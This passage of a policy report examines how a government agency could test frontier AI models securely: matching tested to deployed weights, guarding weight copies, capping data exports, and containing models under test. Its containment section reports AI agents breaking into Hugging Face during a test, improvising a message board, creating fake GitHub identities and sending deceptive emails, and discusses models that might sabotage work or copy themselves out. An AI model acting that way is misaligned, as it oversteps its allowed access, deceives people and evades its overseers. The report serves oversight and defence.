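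| Who could tamper with the result | Developer | Developer, with more risk of discovery | Neither side alone in principle; in practice perhaps the host | Agency, or the developer when it delivers the model |
| What a breach would expose | Tests, results and a tester's login | Whatever the evaluators saw or copied, and tests left on the developer's machines | Tests, weights or both, depending on the host | Weights, tests and results |

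An agency could reasonably start with remote access and visit the developer when it needs records or doubts the answers. An enclave makes sense for a valuable set of unclassified questions that the agency wants to reuse. The case for a government copy is strongest when the questions are classified and testers need to change them as they go. Even then, a cleared cloud company might be able to host the model on a classified network, so the agency never holds the file.

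### The Huawei centre

Britain has tried a mixture of these arrangements with telephone equipment. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in 2010 to look for security flaws in products that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei sold to British phone networks. Huawei owned and paid for the centre, but its staff held British security clearances and worked under guidance from GCHQ, the government's signals-intelligence agency. They could inspect Huawei's source code in a dedicated building. From 2014 an oversight board led by a senior GCHQ official supervised the work and published annual reports, and outside auditors checked the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

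The arrangement gave the inspectors deep access for years, and they found a great many flaws. But they struggled to show that the code they had inspected was the code running in British networks. Phone equipment runs a program made from source code by a process called a build. A trustworthy build should produce the same program every time, so that inspectors can build the code themselves and compare the result with the installed product. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for this. In its 2018 and 2019 reports, the oversight board said it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks, and the difficulty of matching the inspected code to the installed product was an important reason.

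British officials attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not accuse China of causing them. The government decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American sanctions would force the company to change its chips and suppliers. The centre is therefore a good precedent for letting cleared staff inspect a company's secrets, but also a warning that inspectors may learn little about a product, even over years, if nobody has confirmed that it matches what they inspected.

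### Proving that the tested model is the deployed one

An AI developer could create the same gap accidentally, by updating a model after the test, or deliberately. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers have a commercial reason to swap versions, since changes that make a model safer in a test may make it less useful to customers. MINT Research describes research finding that Meta tried 27 private versions of its models on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and Trask and colleagues say Meta then published the top scorer. The leaderboard measured popularity rather than safety, but the case shows how easily a company can choose the version that will do best in an evaluation.

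Weights are easier to match than phone software because they do not go through a build. The developer can give the agency a hash of the weights file before the test. If the deployed file has the same hash, it is the same file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would also protect the developer's secrets, but the developer could attach the same identifier to a different file.

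Legitimate changes will sometimes prevent the hashes from matching. A developer may convert the weights to a more compact format before release to save money, which changes the hash and may slightly change the model's behaviour. The agency should ask to test the format that customers will use. A helpful-only version, which lacks the trained refusals, usually has different weights and so won't match either. In that case the agency needs hashes for both versions and a record of the training that separates them. It should also run some of its tests on the version customers will get.

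Even with a matching file, a test may not reflect what customers use if the rest of the service differs. The rest includes classifiers, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and sometimes software that sends easy questions to a cheaper model. The agency should record all of these on the day of the test.

The overseer still has to establish what the developer's servers are really running. Enclaves could help because they can attest to a live service as well as to a test. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing its approved versions of the model, the software and the standing instructions. If the developer used the same approved versions in the test and in the public service, an inspector could check the match at any time. Covering a whole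 frontier service would be a large engineering project, and the proof would be only as reliable as the enclaves.

The agency can already use simpler checks. It could visit the developer after release, choose a few production servers at random and watch staff compute the hashes. It could also buy an ordinary account under another name and compare the public model's answers with those from the test. Small differences would prove little, because language models often give different answers to the same question, but a large and consistent gap would justify another visit. Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring to watch for changes in a deployed service, and say an audit's conclusions should lapse when the conditions behind them no longer hold. Under its agreement, an agency could require notice of any change to the weights or safeguards and treat its test result as expired until it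 decides whether the change matters.

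## Running a government facility that holds model weights

The agency may decide that it needs its own copy of a model, probably because its test questions are classified and its testers have to change them as they go. It must then protect a file of about 2.1 terabytes from the day it arrives until someone can prove it was destroyed. The White House's August framework reportedly requires high-security storage and detailed access logs, but the sources who described it to Axios did not explain how either would work.

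An agency could assemble a procedure from the rules for classified information and two sets of recommendations written mainly for AI companies: RAND's lists of security measures and the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues. The rules for classified information may not be enough on their own. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats the data centres behind frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place, and it reviews existing standards for gaps. But an agency has some advantages over a company. It needs its copy of the weights for weeks rather than years, doesn't use it to serve customers, and can replace it if something goes wrong.

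### Arrival and storage

Sending the weights to an agency over a network would open a new route out of the developer's systems. Thiergart and colleagues require encrypted physical media for very large transfers between secure sites, and the same method would suit this handover. The developer encrypts the file, writes it to a new drive and seals the drive in a tamper-evident case. Two couriers carry it, one from the developer and one from the agency. The developer sends the key separately, once the agency confirms that the seal is intact, so anyone who stole the drive on the way could not read the file. Both sides sign a receipt with the drive's serial number, and the agency adds an entry each time the drive changes hands.

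The agency then computes the file's hash and compares it with one the developer sent by another route. A mismatch means the file is damaged, it is the wrong version, or someone has altered it. The agency should also ask for a file format that holds only numbers, since some common formats for weights can contain code that runs when someone loads the file.

The model comes with software, and the testers bring their own tools and questions. All of this should stay in a staging area with no connection to the main system while scanners check it and a person reviews whatever they flag. The scanners should look for hidden attacks on AI models as well as ordinary viruses, although they can't yet catch the most sophisticated ones.

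The weights stay encrypted in storage, and the key sits in a hardware module that uses it without revealing it. An administrator who copied the disk would get nothing useful. For SL5, RAND recommends having no way to recover a lost key, because a recovery system gives thieves another way to steal it. A company that followed this advice might lose an expensive model, but an agency could ask the developer for another copy. For the same reason, the agency should exclude the weights from its routine backups.

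No single person should be able to unlock the weights. The agency can give two officials each part of what the hardware needs to release them. This protects against employees who are disloyal or have been tricked or threatened. The NSA introduced a two-person rule for its system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, copied a huge number of its files. The rule fails if the second person approves everything without looking, or if the two conspire. In its catalogue of controls, NIST suggests rotating the duty to make conspiracy harder.

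### The machines and the room

To use the model, the agency loads the weights onto AI chips that have no connection to the internet or its office network. Thiergart and colleagues go further and put one isolated network inside another. Only the inner network holds the weights, and it runs only software that the organisation has already tested and signed. Researchers work on the outer network and send requests to the model across a controlled boundary. An attacker who took over a researcher's machine could query the model but not open the weights file.

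The building also has to block less obvious ways of stealing data. Electronic equipment gives off faint signals that a skilled eavesdropper can sometimes read from a distance, so the draft calls for filtered power and metal shielding around the room and the racks. It bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones, and allows windows only where safety codes require them. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stop anyone from following a colleague in. Much of this comes from the US government's standard for rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence, so an agency may be able to borrow an existing room if it can find one with enough power and cooling for a rack of AI chips.

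Suppliers are another risk, because someone could tamper with equipment before it arrives. RAND wants organisations to secure the whole supply chain from SL3 upwards, including the supply of air conditioners. Thiergart and colleagues would have the buyer test the security features on a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. For encrypted traffic between buildings, they follow an NSA rule and require two encryption devices from different manufacturers in series, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. An agency with only a few servers could inspect all of them. It should also keep every failed drive, since returning one under warranty could send part of the model to a repair shop.

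Current AI chips don't meet the draft's requirements. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, some protections depend on the server's main processor rather than on the AI chip, and the manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Until better chips are available, the agency has to rely more heavily on the physical security of the room and the trustworthiness of the people in it.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that proven technology is enough to build an SL5 facility for running finished models, although RAND had concluded two years earlier that SL5 was not yet achievable. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them through data diodes (devices that pass data in only one direction), and uses mathematical proofs to check the most critical components. RAND recommends this approach for national security work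 and wants detailed design and prototyping to begin.

The facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. These restrictions rule out most commercial uses but are less of a problem for an agency that wants to ask a model a few thousand questions. They would be a serious problem for a tester who wanted to train the model further or try a new tool halfway through testing.

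### The people with access

RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. CAISI has roughly 30 staff, so it could easily meet that limit unless evaluators from many other agencies joined its tests.

Few of those people need the file itself. RAND recommends that users reach the weights only through software that makes the weights hard to copy. The agency could let three or four custodians load and delete the model, and give testers accounts that let them query it and run approved operations. Charnock and colleagues suggest separating duties, an idea they take from other industries. In a model facility, custodians wouldn't control the logs, and testers couldn't approve the export of their own results.

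Government background checks go deeper than those a private employer can run. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of private vetting as a substitute. They would allow only people from the highest tier unescorted access to the secure area, with at least two present at all times and a fresh check every 13 months.

A security clearance mostly covers a person's past, but a recruiter may approach an employee years later. RAND points out that a foreign intelligence service doesn't have to admit who it is. It can pose as any group the employee sympathises with, so a tester who thinks AI companies are too secretive might hear from someone claiming to be a transparency campaigner. The recruiter can start by asking for a trivial favour and later use it to blackmail the employee.

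The agency has to watch for changes in behaviour, and managers have to report what they see. Jack Teixeira, an American air national guardsman, posted classified documents in an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that some of his superiors had known he was looking at intelligence he did not need and had failed to report it fully. Monitoring software alone would not have fixed that failure to report.

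Logs should record every time someone unlocks, loads, queries or exports anything, and should be stored on a separate machine where nobody can edit them. Logs help more with identifying a leaker than with preventing a leak. In 2017, after a report reached a news website, the NSA checked who had printed it and found six people, one of whom, Reality Winner, had emailed the website from her work computer.

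Later employment is harder to control. A tester who learns how one developer trains its models may want to work for another, and federal ethics law would do little to prevent it. The main statute bars former officials from representing a new employer before the government on matters they handled, but not from doing technical work for it. Thiergart and colleagues include post-employment restrictions for the highest tier, but leave the details to a separate document. A broad ban would probably be hard to enforce in California, where several frontier developers are based and the law voids most non-compete agreements. The agency could instead pay departing testers for a few months of leave while their knowledge goes out of date. It should also keep testers from seeing training details that their tests don't require.

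### Limiting the data that leaves

An isolated facility still has to send out results, and a thief could try to hide the weights among them. The agency can install hardware that caps the speed of all outgoing traffic. A thief who takes over the facility's software can't raise the cap, and it works even if nobody notices the theft.

A 2.1-terabyte file contains 16.8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection speed gives the shortest time someone would need to send out the whole file. The table also shows the time for a copy compressed to a quarter of the size, or four bits per weight. This copy would lose some quality but probably still be worth stealing.

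| Outgoing limit | Full 2.1-terabyte copy | Copy compressed to a quarter | Share of the full copy that could leave in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.7 hours | 1.2 hours | All of it |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days | 5 days | All of it |
| 1 megabit per second | 194 days | 49 days | 15% |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.5% |

A limit of ten megabits per second would let the whole model out during a 30-day review. One megabit per second would keep even the compressed copy from getting out in full in that time, but not if the agency kept the model for another month. The limit also has to suit the model's size, since a small model of 80 gigabytes could be copied out at one megabit per second in just over a week. Thiergart and colleagues therefore don't set a figure, and say an organisation needs other controls if its model is not much larger than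 the results it has to send out.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly about such bandwidth limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. Both could be right about the damage, because it depends on the work. A limit of one megabit per second would still let the agency export almost 11 gigabytes a day, or roughly 2.7 billion tokens of plain text, which is far more than its staff could read.

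Activations are much bulkier. If one layer produces 10,000 values for each token, at two bytes per value, the same connection could carry the activations for only about six tokens a second. Exporting the activations from a modest experiment on a million tokens would take nearly two days, so the testers would have to analyse them inside the facility and send out only the conclusions. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this approach generally, and suggest removing the model's reasoning text from its answers before they leave the facility. An overseer may need to keep that text because it can show that a model suspected it was being tested, but the overseer can read it inside the facility.

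The cap does not stop someone from carrying the model out. A fast portable drive can copy 2.1 terabytes in about 35 minutes. Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, took classified material home for about two decades, and in 2016 the FBI seized some 50 terabytes of data from his property. Not all of it was classified, but 50 terabytes is about 24 copies of the model. The facility therefore needs machines without usable ports, searches at the door, and a rule that nobody works alone. For SL5, RAND wants these precautions to stop even approved staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

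The cap also does not protect small secrets, since 100 megabytes of training code could leave in under 15 minutes at one megabit per second. RAND notes in its work on algorithmic insights that a visitor can learn some training know-how by glancing at a screen, without any network connection. Someone who did not run the test should therefore check each export, and the facility should keep the developer's documents on a different system from the weights.

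### Containing the model under test

The facility also has to stop the model from acting on systems outside the test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test and were not supposed to attack a real company. UK AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 evaluation runs in 2026, or about one for every six runs. The rate depends on the model and the task, so it is a poor guide to how often the next model will do the same. But an agency that plans hundreds of runs should expect some unauthorised actions.

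Much of the security described so far would also help against a model that tries to sabotage work or copy itself out. Thiergart and colleagues regard such a model as a kind of insider threat, and think the defences against it overlap substantially with those against foreign states. But they have not yet added measures aimed specifically at such a model, and an evaluation facility needs some because its testers deliberately give the model tools and ask it to attack things, often after removing its safeguards.

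A cap on outgoing data protects the weights because they are enormous. It does not provide containment, since a cyberattack may need only a few kilobytes. A connection slow enough to protect the weights for months would still be fast enough for an attack on another organisation. Containment requires having no route to outside systems, and the agency should achieve this by leaving out the cable rather than relying on a software setting that someone could get wrong.

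The agency should also keep the model separate from the tools it uses. The weights can stay on the inner network while the model's commands run on other machines, which hold nothing valuable and connect only to practice targets inside the building. If the model breaks out of its sandbox, it reaches those practice targets. Thiergart and colleagues recommend a similar separation for companies whose models run their own research experiments.

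OpenAI's agents improvised a message board, which suggests that isolating each agent from the internet is not enough if the agents can reach one another. Unless a test is meant to study cooperation, each run should have its own machines, and staff should wipe them before the next run so that the model can't leave anything for a later copy to find. The scoring program, correct answers, logs and monitoring system belong on machines the model can't reach. Someone on duty needs the authority to cut the power without asking the testers first.

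Finally, staff should treat everything the model writes as potentially dangerous. A tester who exported a program written by the model and ran it on an office computer would bypass every barrier in the building. The agency can allow exports only as plain text and require anyone running the model's code to do so inside the facility.

### Wiping the copy and proving it

At the end of the review, the custodians delete the encryption keys first, which makes every properly encrypted copy unreadable at once. NIST's guidance on wiping storage media allows this method only if the data were encrypted from the start and the agency can account for every copy of the key. The custodians then switch off the AI chips, whose working memory loses its contents without power, and wipe or destroy the drives. The NSA's rules require solid-state drives that have held classified data to be ground into particles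 about two millimetres across, so an agency that tests models with classified questions should budget for new drives for each evaluation.

The drive that came from the developer is rarely the only place that holds the weights. Servers may save part of the model to disk when they crash or run short of memory, and testers who have trained the model further will have created new versions. The custodians should keep a list of where all these copies are stored from the first day, because they are unlikely to remember every location afterwards.

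Two witnesses, one of them from the developer, then sign a certificate that gives each drive's serial number, the destruction method and the date. They compare it with the receipt from the day the weights arrived and with the custodians' list. The certificate proves only that the agency destroyed the drives it knew about, but the logs can show that another copy is unlikely. For example, if the hardware at the boundary counted 40 gigabytes of outgoing data during the whole review, no more than 2% of the full-size file could have left by that route. That count would not include a copy carried out on a hidden drive, so the witnesses should also see the records of door searches and connected devices.

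### Responding to a suspected theft

The agency should act on a reasonable suspicion of a breach, because confirming one may take months. It should first cut the facility's outgoing connections and lock the accounts involved. Staff should not wipe or restart the machines yet, because investigators will need the contents of memory to work out what happened.

Several organisations then need to know:

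- **The developer**, within hours, even if the agreement allows 72. The developer can do more than anyone else to limit the damage, and its own systems may be under attack too.
- **CISA**, generally within an hour of the agency identifying an incident on an unclassified system, or the NSA if the system was classified.
- **The FBI**, which investigates. The law requires agencies to tell it immediately if classified information may have reached a foreign power.
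- **Congress**, within seven days of the agency having good reason to believe that a major incident has occurred.
- **Other developers** whose models or documents are in the same facility.

The agency can cancel passwords, badges and security certificates, and the developer can replace any credentials or network details that appeared in stolen documents. If the thief took an encrypted file without the key, destroying every remaining copy of the key makes the file useless. Testers can retire stolen test questions. If the testers had found flaws in the developer's safeguards, the developer can fix them on its public service, but the fix will not reach the stolen copy of the model.

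Once a thief has a readable copy of the weights, nobody can revoke it the way they could a stolen password. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights. The thief can also make perfect copies at almost no cost and store them offline. After the LLaMA leak in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but people had already downloaded the files. Takedown notices would not help against a state that stole a model, because it would not post the files on a website.

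The response therefore turns to limiting harm, which RAND's study did not cover. Cloud companies could look for customers running the stolen model, but they couldn't identify it by its hash if the thief had retrained or compressed it. If the model was good at finding software flaws, the government could warn the organisations most likely to be attacked and share any flaws its own testers had found with the model's help. The developer might also release the model to trusted defenders earlier than planned. These steps are easier if the agency and the developer rehearse them together before the weights arrive.

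If a model leaks, the developer and the agency may disagree about who lost it. The developer could help settle the question by making changes to the agency's copy that are too small to affect its behaviour but would reveal where a leaked file came from. The marked copy would no longer have the same hash as the public version, so the developer would have to document the changes, and a thief might erase the mark by retraining the model. But the mark would give the developer much better evidence for a contract claim, and it could also clear an agency that had done nothing wrong.

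### How an outside reviewer could check

Certification alone is weak evidence that a facility is secure. Under the draft SL5 standard, an organisation's own chief security officer can approve its secure rooms, and Thiergart and colleagues question how much assurance this gives compared with government accreditation. A testing agency could have a separate part of government approve its facility, as usually happens with rooms for sensitive intelligence. A developer that distrusts the government as a whole would also want an outside inspection, for example by a security-cleared private firm that both sides accept.

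The reviewer has no finished standard to apply. NIST was collecting comments on Guo and Tomlinson's threat analysis until September 25, 2026. The reviewer would have to use the agreement between the agency and the developer instead, which is a good reason to write specific controls into it.

The most convincing check of the facility's security is to have an expert team try to steal a meaningless file, which the agency can load before any real weights arrive, making it the same size as the weights and protecting it in the same way. RAND recommends automated and manual attempts of this kind for SL4. From SL3 up, it recommends an elite external team with substantial funding, access to the system's design and code, and permission to act as a disloyal employee. The reviewer can also measure the limit on how fast data can leave the facility by sending data out as fast as possible and timing the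 transfer.

RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The reviewer should test each layer with the others switched off, because a strong outer layer can hide that the ones behind it don't work. To test containment, the team could put a capable model in the facility, with the dummy file and a harmless target just outside the permitted area, and see whether the model reaches either.

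Records can show whether staff follow the rules on an ordinary day. A reviewer could pick ten entries at random from the access log and look for the matching badge records, second approvals and export checks. The reviewer could also choose a few drives from the original receipts and ask to see each drive or its certificate of destruction. If two people approved every request within seconds, they probably aren't checking the requests as the two-person rule intends.

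A failed test theft shows only that one team could not succeed in the time it had, and a foreign intelligence service may have years and better tools. A reviewer can therefore give a developer good reason to believe the facility would stop criminals and most insiders, but much less reason to believe it would stop a leading state. The developer should get the test result before it sends the weights, along with a list of the faults the team found and the date the agency fixed each one.

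## Counting what security costs the oversight itself

An agency that tests frontier models would need skilled staff, AI chips and good questions even if nobody wanted to steal anything. The burden of security is what the agency gives up beyond that by running the same tests in a guarded, isolated facility. Some of this is money, but the agency may lose more through delays, people and tools it can't use, and findings it can't publish.

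### Money

Vetting all of CAISI's roughly 30 staff would cost less than $200,000, since the government has in recent years charged agencies between $5,000 and $6,000 for a top-secret background investigation. A secure room would cost more. Builders commonly quote $350 to $1,000 per square foot for one that meets the standard for sensitive intelligence, so a 2,000-square-foot room would cost $700,000 to $2 million before adding power and cooling for AI chips. The computer system also needs official approval. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office reported that cloud companies put the cost of a federal security authorisation at about $300,000 to $3.7 million. Those authorisations cover unclassified services, so the figures are only a rough guide to the cost of authorising a classified system.

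An agency can't add these figures up to get a price for SL4 or SL5. RAND's figures of $10 million for SL4 and $1 billion for SL5 are what an attacker might spend on one operation, and the defender's bill could be quite different. The defender would also have to buy AI chips that meet the draft SL5 standard, and nobody sells those yet.

In October 2026 Mingyan Liu proposed, for the Federation of American Scientists, that existing government-funded research centres should test AI models under Executive Order 14409. Her full text, which also appears in the Federation's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. The centres would begin with 15 to 30 evaluations a year. At that rate, each evaluation after the first year would cost between about $700,000 and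 $3.3 million.

Liu estimates that the work would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, of which 12 to 18, or a little under a third, would go on building secure infrastructure, including isolated networks and AI chips. Security's true share could be lower, because the centres would need chips anyway, or higher, because testers also lose time to security procedures. Liu calls the staffing figures very general and hypothetical, and says a firm budget would need a formal estimate from the Defense Department.

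CAISI's $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press. Liu's programme would cost two to five times CAISI's current budget to run, but less than Britain already spends on its institute. The programme is beyond CAISI's means, but the US government could easily pay for it.

### A 30-day review

Suppose a developer sends its weights to a government facility at the start of the 30-day review. After the drive arrives and passes its checks, engineers have to get the model running on unfamiliar machines and compare a few of its answers with the developer's to confirm that the copy works. If all this takes ten days, the agency has about 14 working days left for testing, fewer than the 20 that Charnock and colleagues recommend.

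The table compares this with other arrangements. The set-up times are illustrative, and the last column assumes nobody works at weekends.

| Arrangement | Days lost to set-up | Calendar days left | Working days left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stays on the developer's servers | 1 | 29 | About 21 |
| Government copy, with a rehearsed procedure | 4 | 26 | About 19 |
| Government copy, first attempt | 10 | 20 | About 14 |
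| Government copy, but the system has no security approval yet | More than 30 | 0 | 0 |

The danger in the last row is real, because approving a new government computer system commonly takes from several months to more than a year. The agency needs to get its facility approved before any model arrives, on terms that treat each new model as data to load rather than as a new system.

Clearances take too long as well. In late 2024 the government took about eight months on average to process a top-secret clearance, even excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Temporary clearances are quicker but usually don't admit people to the most sensitive programmes. If the test is classified, anyone who isn't already cleared when the developer offers the model won't take part in the review.

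A ten-day set-up would have taken only a ninth of the 90 days in the order's earlier draft. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. An agency could recover some of the lost time by agreeing to count the 30 days from when the model first runs in the facility, but the developer would then wait longer to release it. The agency could also start unclassified tests on the developer's servers on the first day, while the custodians set up the copy for classified tests.

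The review may burden the developer more than the order suggests. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the reported limits on employees' access during the 30 days seem to apply to the company's own staff. The wording could equally refer to government employees. If Nolan is right, a developer that uses its unreleased models for research would lose some of that use for a month, which is a strong reason not to volunteer.

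### People and tools that can't enter

A US security clearance normally requires citizenship, which excludes many AI researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that 37% of the top researchers working at American institutions had taken their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. Some of those who studied in China will have become citizens since, but an agency that can hire only citizens still has far fewer candidates than a developer.

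The rule could exclude the developer's engineers too. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, quotes the June export-control letter on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which barred every foreign national from the two models, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". Anthropic suspended access for all its customers to avoid compliance problems. A classified facility would have a similar difficulty whenever the engineer who best understood a model's software was not American.

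The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. It thinks outside testers may be particularly helpful in classified subjects, where developers often lack the data or expertise. Security therefore excludes the most testers in the subjects where developers most need outside help.

Staff who do get access spend some of their time on security instead of testing. If guarding the weights and checking exports took six of CAISI's roughly 30 staff, about a fifth of the centre's workforce would be doing security work.

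Isolation also removes tools that testers rely on. METR's investigators needed a commercial AI model to help them read the Hugging Face transcripts in the time they had. An offline facility can't connect to one, so it would need to host a second capable model, whose weights would also need protection. Security review also slows experiments. If staff take a day to check each new version of a tool, a tester who would have tried ten versions in an afternoon needs two working weeks.

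Some behaviour may also be harder to provoke in an isolated facility. The 19 unsanctioned actions UK AISI recorded came from tests where it had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Nolan. The actions included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. An isolated facility would have protected the people the models targeted, but testers there would have needed a convincing imitation of the internet to see the same behaviour. UK AISI is now building network controls and real-time monitoring, which might let it keep some realistic tests without the harm.

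### CAISI stops publishing

The harm to public accountability is easier to document than the other harms, though security explains only some of it. In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies. When asked about the change, a White House spokeswoman did not explain why publication had to stop. She said that the whole administration was working closely together on the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was protecting the American people while promoting innovation.

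The centre was still not publishing in November, three months after the White House finished the framework the order required, although the halt had sounded temporary. The Associated Press reports that Congress began asking for an explanation in August. Some critics of the centre's informal reporting to the White House fear officials could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

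Protecting developers' confidentiality doesn't require this silence, since CAISI published assessments before June while testing companies' models under agreement. But it had no firm duty to publish. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about testing either, so officials could stop publishing without breaking a promise to the public.

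As the Associated Press points out, the government crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. Those tests are an imperfect comparison for tests of AI models, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker in a way that crash-test results cannot. Publishing only a score and a short description of the method would carry much less risk.

### The secret framework and smaller developers

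In August the White House told the companies at a briefing that it would not publish its testing framework. It gave no reason when Semafor asked for one for its article *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. In October it refused to release the document in a freedom-of-information case, The Information reported.

Others have made the case for secrecy. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) is otherwise critical of the order but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. A Semafor columnist, in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, adds that early knowledge of a model could help the government with cyber offence and defence, uses it would want to keep private anyway.

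These reasons justify hiding test questions and working exploits, but not the rest of the framework. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues for narrow restrictions on dangerous details and against hiding definitions such as "covered model". Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes publishing the kinds of capability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA's director decides. An attacker would learn little from a published rule that covered any model able to break into a well-defended network unaided.

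Smaller developers have more specific complaints. Nolan reports that only a handful of companies were present for the discussion of the framework. Some companies that release open-weight models, which the framework apparently excludes, don't know whether they could submit one. They worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Exclusion could also help them, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles while catching up. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published.

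Secrecy may also reduce testing. Industry sources told Semafor that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they knew too little about. Liu points out that even a company that takes part can't examine the classified benchmark or check that officials apply it the same way to its competitors. If the benchmark is faulty, the NSA could delay a harmless model or overlook a dangerous one, and few people outside government would be able to notice.

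Publishing more would not cost much. Liu estimates that writing public criteria for trusted partners would cost $2.5 million, including a team of five to ten staff and a public comment period, and that keeping them up to date would cost less than $1 million a year.

### The request about UK AISI

In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed by Mint. A senior official said the White House wanted to review the models and make sure American systems were secure before American partners received them. The official described this as the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies."

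Anthropic had not given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, and said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but wrote that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear in October whether the unpublished framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments.

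The official's reason has some force. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, the first government to test it gets a head start on repairing them. Each extra group of testers also adds accounts that a thief could steal. But if the American review takes the full 30 days and the developer releases the model the next day, UK AISI can start only after release, too late for its findings to affect the release decision. The public would also lose the opinion of a second tester, with about eight times CAISI's budget, while CAISI is publishing nothing.

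The two governments could test at the same time instead, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. If UK AISI used the developer's servers, this would not create another copy of the weights. American officials could still ask for a few days' notice before UK AISI published anything.

### Whether security makes oversight too expensive

There is little public evidence for the argument that strict security makes up for its burden on oversight by making developers willing to share. Two examples support it: Google DeepMind let outsiders test a model in an enclave that kept the weights on Google's infrastructure, and several trading firms told the CFTC that they would accept demands for source code if they could contest them. But five frontier developers signed agreements with CAISI without any public proof that it could resist a capable thief. Good protection for weights and training details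 probably does make developers more willing to share, particularly if the agency wants a copy, but secrecy about the rules seems to make companies that haven't seen them less willing.

Sharing a facility would spread its startup cost over more evaluations. Liu's estimate for the first year is $10 million to $25 million higher than her estimate for later years, a difference that roughly equals the startup cost. That adds $700,000 to $1.7 million to each evaluation if the facility hosts 15, but only $70,000 to $170,000 if it hosts 30 a year for five years. Enclaves could be cheaper still for fixed sets of unclassified questions, because they don't need a government building.

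However, a shared facility would seldom hold just one model. If each of 15 to 30 annual evaluations lasted 30 days, it would hold between one and two and a half models on average, and more when several developers planned releases for the same month. Each model would need its own storage and staff to keep one developer's secrets from another. The facility would also be a bigger target, so some of the savings should go to stronger defences.

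Liu answers that the country already has suitable institutions in its federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit bodies, often run by universities, that work mainly for a sponsoring agency. She names four with experience of classified computing work, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All have secure facilities and cleared staff, so they would avoid the longest delays in the 30-day review.

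Under Liu's plan, the Defense Department would assign each test to a centre, and the developer would give that centre direct access to the model. The centre would report whether the model was above or below each classified standard, or that it couldn't tell, and the NSA's director would still make the final decision. Liu compares this to the federal approval of cloud services, in which independent assessors write the security report and officials decide whether to accept the risk. Developers don't fund the centres, so the centres have less reason than a private auditor would to favour them.

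Liu acknowledges that an extra organisation takes time and money to coordinate, but thinks existing contracts would keep this manageable. Congress limits how many staff-years the Defense Department can buy from its centres, but her programme would use less than 1% of the current ceiling of 6,053. The Government Accountability Office has raised concerns about such centres, including weak oversight, contracts awarded without competition, and drift beyond their mission. Liu replies that these are problems of management and cost that do not significantly reduce the centres' technical ability. She also considers giving the work to CAISI, but doubts that it has the staff to do enough evaluations in 30 days.

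Liu's reply on independence is less convincing. The centres would be separate from the developers but not from the Defense Department, which sponsors them and includes the NSA. They must also fully disclose their activities to the department. Liu counts this as an advantage because security agencies could monitor the work closely, but Anthropic, which is in court with the department, would have good reason to see it as a threat. An agreement could bar the department from using test material in procurement, but that agreement would have to override the centres' ordinary duty to disclose.

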